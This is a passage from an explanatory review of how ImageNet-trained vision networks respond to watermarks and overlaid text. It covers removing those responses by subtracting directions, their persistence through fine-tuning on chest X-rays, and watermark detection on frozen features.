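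They tested this on 250 validation photographs, 50 each from "carton" and the four classes that VGG-16 most often confuses with it: "crate", "envelope", "packet" and "safe". They copied three real watermarks from carton training pictures and laid them at half opacity over some of the photographs from the other four classes.

With watermarks on a quarter of those photographs, accuracy over the five classes fell from about 82% to 76%, which means the network classified roughly 15 fewer photographs correctly. Subtracting the fourth subspace's excess relevance recovered 3.6 points, or nine photographs. Subtracting that of any of the other three subspaces helped less. The gain was larger with watermarks on half the photographs. On clean photographs, the corrected network was as accurate as the original.

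The clean result is reassuring but not a very demanding test, because the validation cartons have no Chinese watermarks and lose little when the watermark evidence is removed. The recovery at 25% may be incomplete partly because the average that stays in place includes watermarked cartons, which make up a little under half of the class, so it still contains some of the watermark's effect.

As an alternative, the researchers retrained VGG-16's last layer on pictures with added watermarks. This also raised accuracy substantially, and the gain was larger when more of the training pictures had the mark. Subtracting the subspace requires no retraining or pictures with added watermarks, but a person still has to decide which subspace to subtract.

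This experiment is the best evidence that the carton watermark is separable from the other evidence for the carton class inside VGG-16. It doesn't establish how many channels are involved, because a 128-dimensional subspace could contain a single text channel, a direction that mixes hundreds of channels, or several text-related directions.

### Can one remove a direction without disturbing the rest?

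The two-channel example suggests a trade-off between removing a mark completely and leaving other information intact. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew and colleagues (May 2026) tested this trade-off for 16 ways of choosing a direction. They removed each direction by setting the component along it to zero, then measured the network's accuracy on clean images, which should not fall, and on marked images, which should return to the clean level.

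For watermarks, they laid class names over photographs and found each direction from 500 pairs of clean and marked images. In SigLIP, the word "husky" lowered accuracy on cats by 16 points, and "church" lowered accuracy on goldfish by 12. The table shows how much of the loss remained after removing the direction, along with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for detecting the mark.

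| How they chose the direction | Loss remaining, "husky" / "church" | F1, "husky" / "church" |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 39% / 69% | 0.89 / 0.97 |
| Difference between average marked and clean activations | 11% / 19% | 0.88 / 0.77 |
| Main direction of change from each photograph to its marked copy | 4% / 15% | 0.51 / 0.54 |

The support vector machine, the kind of classifier that P-ClArC uses, detected "church" best but left more than two thirds of the damage. The direction that undid the most damage barely detected the mark. This fits the distinction between (1, −1) and (1, 0) in the example. The test set has only 50 photographs of each class, so the percentages depend on a few images, but the order is the same for both words.

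Removing any one of the three directions lowered accuracy on clean photographs by no more than a tenth of a point. Larger drops appeared on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits labelled with attributes such as beards and lipstick, many of which occur together. In DINOv2, removing the difference of averages for an attribute lowered accuracy at telling men from women by 15.3 points on portraits without that attribute, compared with 0.02 points when the support vector machine's direction was removed.

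The researchers also removed one attribute's direction and checked how well they could still detect another attribute. In the worst case for each attribute, detection kept 97% of its AUC when the directions came from the support vector machine and 82% when they were differences of averages.

These results are relevant to the method but not to the units of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, because they come from planted class names in CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. The words lowered CLIP's accuracy even more than SigLIP's, but had no effect on DINOv2 for these two pairs. The carton watermark in VGG-16 may be easier or harder to separate from its surroundings.

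*SwordBench* also covers sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is meant to represent one thing, even where a single channel responds to several. The researchers trained an autoencoder for each of the three networks, with about 24,600 directions, of which 64 are active for any image.

Computing the difference of averages through SigLIP's sparse autoencoder mostly didn't help for the planted words. It left 24% of the loss for "husky" and 56% for "church", compared with 11% and 19% without the autoencoder. On an ImageNet-trained network, one could test every direction of a sparse autoencoder with random characters, as Bykov and colleagues did with channels.

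### What this does to a count of units

If the response to a watermark is spread across many channels, the number of text units depends even more on the threshold. Suppose a watermark shifts 100 channels by one standard deviation each. Each channel then has an AUC of 0.76, so a threshold of 0.7 gives 100 sensitive units and a threshold of 0.8 gives none. In both cases the network may have a single code for the watermark that involves all 100 channels.

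If the watermark signal were spread more weakly across channels, each channel's response would fall below any reasonable threshold. With a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, each channel has an AUC of 0.58. If the channels otherwise vary independently, their sum has an AUC of 0.98, so the next layer could detect the watermark almost perfectly. The many class outputs that respond to Chinese characters in the survey of twenty networks could therefore come from a few text units, many weak ones or a mixture.

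Conversely, a single channel can respond to both text and other things. Switching off channel 1 in the example removes its information about texture along with the watermark's effect. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same difficulty for a method that weakens neurons one at a time. The method can remove an unwanted strategy only if that strategy uses different neurons from the valid ones.

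The proposed remedy instead weakens directions, which it chooses by principal component analysis of the available data. Strategies that appear in these data should lie mostly along the directions with the most variance, so the method can suppress the other directions without anyone knowing what they detect. This would suit the carton watermark if the available pictures were free of it, like the validation cartons. With the original training pictures, the method would treat the watermark as a pattern to preserve.

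Single channels are still meaningful. Zhou and colleagues found that random mixtures of channels match fewer recognisable concepts than individual channels do. Unit 154 of ResNet-18 reaches an AUC of 0.94 for Chinese characters on its own, so at least in that layer, one channel provides most of the information a detector needs.

To settle whether VGG-16 represents the watermark in one channel or many, one could train a linear classifier to detect added characters from the best single channel, then from the best five, and so on up to all 512. If the AUC on new photographs hardly rises after the first few channels, the network represents the watermark mainly in those channels. If it keeps rising, a list of text units would leave out much of the response.

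## What happens to the detectors when a network is reused

Many people who download an ImageNet-trained network want to use it for another task, such as reading X-rays. Reusing a network, called transfer learning, takes fewer labelled images than training from scratch because the network already has features for edges, textures and shapes. It may also have units that respond to watermarks, which don't help with the new task.

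### Frozen features and full fine-tuning

Fixed-feature transfer freezes the network up to the feature layer and trains only a new output layer, so the text units keep responding as before. Li and colleagues did something similar when they retrained ResNet-50's last layer. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so a text unit could weaken or start detecting something else.

Full fine-tuning may still leave a text detector largely intact. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain why with a linear classifier. Suppose it gives a weight of 1 to an object's shape and 3 to a watermark, and none of the new images has a watermark. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so it might raise the shape's weight to 2 but would leave the watermark's at 3. A watermark on a later image would still add 3 to the score. In a deep network,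 however, a text unit's response can drift even if the new images contain no text, because the layers beneath it also serve other units.

Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, trained a ResNet-18 on them and reused it on datasets without the square. Adding the square to test images caused errors across a range of new tasks. The effect was weaker after full fine-tuning, where the other architectures they tried seemed more resistant than ResNet-18. The effect after transfer did not clearly depend on how many of the dog pictures had the square, so even a rare mark might carry over.

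They also tested patterns that ImageNet networks had learned without any tampering. After both kinds of reuse, laying a chain-link pattern over CIFAR-10 photographs shifted the networks' predictions heavily towards one class, even though CIFAR-10 has no fence class. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 did not shift this way, so the response came from the ImageNet training. They did not test text, but a chain-link overlay is fairly similar to a watermark.

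The new training data can counteract an inherited response. When the square appeared equally often in all the new classes, full fine-tuning removed its effect, but training only a new output layer did not fully remove it. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reports a related result for CelebA portraits. Changing the strength of a spurious correlation in the fine-tuning data from 20% to 30% cut the bias almost in half without changing performance.

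### DenseNet-121 after training on chest X-rays

In *DORA*, Bykov and colleagues followed two of DenseNet-121's text detectors, channel 427 for Latin letters and channel 768 for Chinese characters, through full fine-tuning on CheXpert. This dataset has 224,316 training images of chest X-rays, each labeled for several findings. The fine-tuned network reached an AUC of 0.88 on the validation images, so it had learned the new task reasonably well.

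Channel 427's AUC for added Latin text fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. If the activations are normally distributed, the text shifted them by about 1.24 standard deviations, down from 1.41. Channel 768 still had a high AUC for Chinese characters, and both channels were still outliers in their layer.

Channel 768, which detects Chinese text, is probably the more informative case. X-rays often have letters on them, such as a marker for the left or right side, so a Latin detector could have remained useful during training on CheXpert. But the CheXpert images come from a hospital in California and are unlikely to contain much Chinese text. Channel 768 survived anyway, which suggests that fine-tuning can leave a detector in place even when it isn't useful for the new task.

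Bykov and colleagues did not test whether text changed any diagnosis. Channel 427's AUC of 0.81 does not show that it did, because the AUC would be the same even if the new output layer gave the channel zero weight. Adding characters to X-rays and recording the change in each output would show whether text affects the diagnoses. The published test of channel 768 used ImageNet photographs, and the channel may behave differently on X-rays.

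The experiment also lacks a DenseNet-121 trained on CheXpert from scratch. Some channels in such a network would probably respond to added text too, because text consists of thin, high-contrast strokes. If none came close to 0.81 for Latin letters, that would be good evidence that the detector was inherited.

### Annotations on X-rays in other networks

More recently, *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) tracked an attention head (one of several parallel attention computations within a layer) as a transformer was fine-tuned on chest X-rays. The head responds to text annotations in the corners of the images. Its behaviour counted as spurious on 61.5% of 200 X-rays before fine-tuning and on 62.5% after 15 epochs of training all 12 layers. Of the 123 X-rays affected at the start, 121 still were at the end.

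The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may reinforce the head's response to annotations, because annotations can help with the task when a hospital places them consistently. A net rise of two images is very weak evidence for that, but the head clearly still responded to annotations. The training settings may have contributed, because the earlier layers could change only slowly. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was at most 0.00002 and fell by 15% with each layer towards the input.

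General features can also survive this kind of training. *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation* (2025) tested how well networks could still classify ImageNet photographs after fine-tuning on medical images. A transformer pre-trained with class labels forgot less than OpenCLIP and DINOv2, which were pre-trained without them. Forgetting was greater after fine-tuning on more complex datasets, including one of chest images. The study did not measure responses to text.

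There is some evidence that annotations affect diagnoses, though not from an ImageNet-trained network. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 classifier on frozen features from PubMedCLIP, a CLIP model fine-tuned on medical images and their captions. The classifier correctly classified all 45 negative test X-rays from one large collection, but misclassified 40% of the 25 negatives from a more varied collection as COVID-19.

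Heatmaps showed that the classifier relied heavily on annotations, which differed between the two collections, so they are a plausible cause of the ten false alarms. But the collections probably differ in other ways too, and Kauffmann and colleagues did not test whether erasing the annotations changed the diagnoses.

### Leaving the most sensitive features out

If the features are frozen, a new output layer can be trained without the text units. *Mark My Words* (Bykov and colleagues) tested this with DenseNet-161 on Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects. The study ranked the network's roughly 2,200 features by their sensitivity to Chinese characters, using $d$, which counts activation and deactivation by text alike. It then trained a new output layer ten times, leaving out between none and half of the features, starting with the most sensitive.

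Leaving out 0.5% of the features (about 11) considerably reduced the new outputs' sensitivity to Chinese characters. Leaving out up to 10% (about 220) reduced it further without a significant loss of accuracy on Caltech-256. The AUCs of the 256 outputs also moved closer together, so fewer outputs reacted strongly to the text in either direction.

The outputs for the new classes react to Chinese characters, possibly because some of the Caltech-256 photographs have watermarks. But the outputs could become sensitive to the characters even if none of the photographs did. Suppose a text unit has an activation of 5 on Chinese characters and 0.5 on the rungs of a ladder. If training gives the unit a weight of 1 to the "ladder" output because of the rungs, a Chinese watermark will later add 5 to the ladder score.

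The result for 0.5% also needs explaining, because a significant proportion of units in the feature layers of these networks respond to Chinese text. Part of the answer is probably that weak responses tend to cancel. If the new task has no use for text, the weights to text units will be positive for some and negative for others. If the weights are independent, with random signs and a typical size of $w$, the typical change in an output is

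$$w\sqrt{\sum_k \delta_k^2}$$

where $\delta_k$ is the change that the text causes in unit $k$. Because the changes are squared, a unit that changes by 3 counts as much as 36 units that change by 0.5. With 11 units of the strong kind and 100 of the weak kind, the typical change is $11.1w$. Without the 11 strong units it is $5w$, less than half as much, although 100 of the 111 responding units remain.

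Removal would work less well if the new dataset also had a shortcut, for example if most of its pictures of one product came from a watermarked catalogue. Training would then give the text units weights that all push towards that product. In the same example, the change would fall only from $83w$ to $50w$, and training could make up for the loss by raising the remaining weights. During full fine-tuning, other units could also learn to detect the text.

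Bykov and colleagues don't report whether removing the features reduced errors on watermarked photographs. They also ranked the features only by their response to Chinese characters, so a detector for Latin letters or a particular logo could have remained. A comparison with removing 220 randomly chosen features would help explain why accuracy didn't fall. If it didn't fall in that case either, the likely reason would be that classifying Caltech-256 images takes fewer than 2,200 features.

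Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP's frozen features to distinguish ImageNet's eight truck classes. They then added a small logo, like the one found on pictures of garbage trucks, to all 400 test photographs. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, or 18 fewer correct classifications, and in 55% of the remaining errors the classifier chose "garbage truck".

Removing five of the most text-responsive channels from an early layer returned accuracy on the photographs with the logo to 85.0%. Removing 20 lowered accuracy to 81.2% with or without the logo, so it is easy to remove too many channels from an early layer.

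The same logo lowered the accuracy of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 from 83.8% to 83.2%, a difference of only two photographs. A reused ImageNet network may therefore react strongly to a line of Chinese characters but hardly at all to a small mark in a corner.

### A watermark detector built on ImageNet features

If ImageNet features contained a good general signal for watermarks, a new output layer should be able to detect them. Ma, Zhao and Bolin (2019), in *An End-to-End Solution for Effectively Demoting Watermarked Images in Image Search*, tested this at Microsoft, where they wanted a search engine to rank watermarked images lower. They used about 1.2 million training images from web searches, including 587,000 that people had labelled as having a visible watermark. They first trained only the output layer of four ImageNet networks, then the whole networks.

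| Network | Accuracy, frozen features | Accuracy, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.9% | 84.5% |
| Inception V3 | 64.1% | 85.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | 68.9% | 84.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 70.6% | 83.9% |

About 52% of the test images had no watermark, so always answering "no watermark" would score 52%. Measured from that baseline, the frozen features gave between about a third and three fifths of the improvement that full training achieved. Too little training probably doesn't explain the gap, because the error with frozen features stopped falling before the tenth epoch.

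Ma and colleagues think that watermark detection probably needs different high-level features from object recognition. ResNet-18's unit 154 may seem to conflict with this, since it alone has an AUC of 0.94 for Chinese characters. If its activations follow bell curves, that AUC corresponds to an accuracy of about 86% with the best cut-off. By the same conversion, the best frozen network here has an AUC of only about 0.78, even though its output layer could combine all the features.

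The tasks are quite different, however. The added Chinese characters are large, while web watermarks include small logos and faint marks. A watermark detector must also ignore ordinary writing in the scene, but a unit that detects text may respond to a shop sign as strongly as to a watermark. In the examples Ma and colleagues show, the fully trained ResNet-50 gave a low watermark probability to several images that contain other text, which suggests that full training helped it ignore such writing.

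The accuracy with frozen features also measures only what a linear layer can extract from the last layer. Earlier layers may have information about small marks that the network discards because it doesn't help to name the object. The score covers watermarks of all kinds, so it is a poor measure of accuracy on Chinese ones. A new output layer trained to detect only Chinese watermarks would probably do much better, since networks like ResNet-18 already have units for them.
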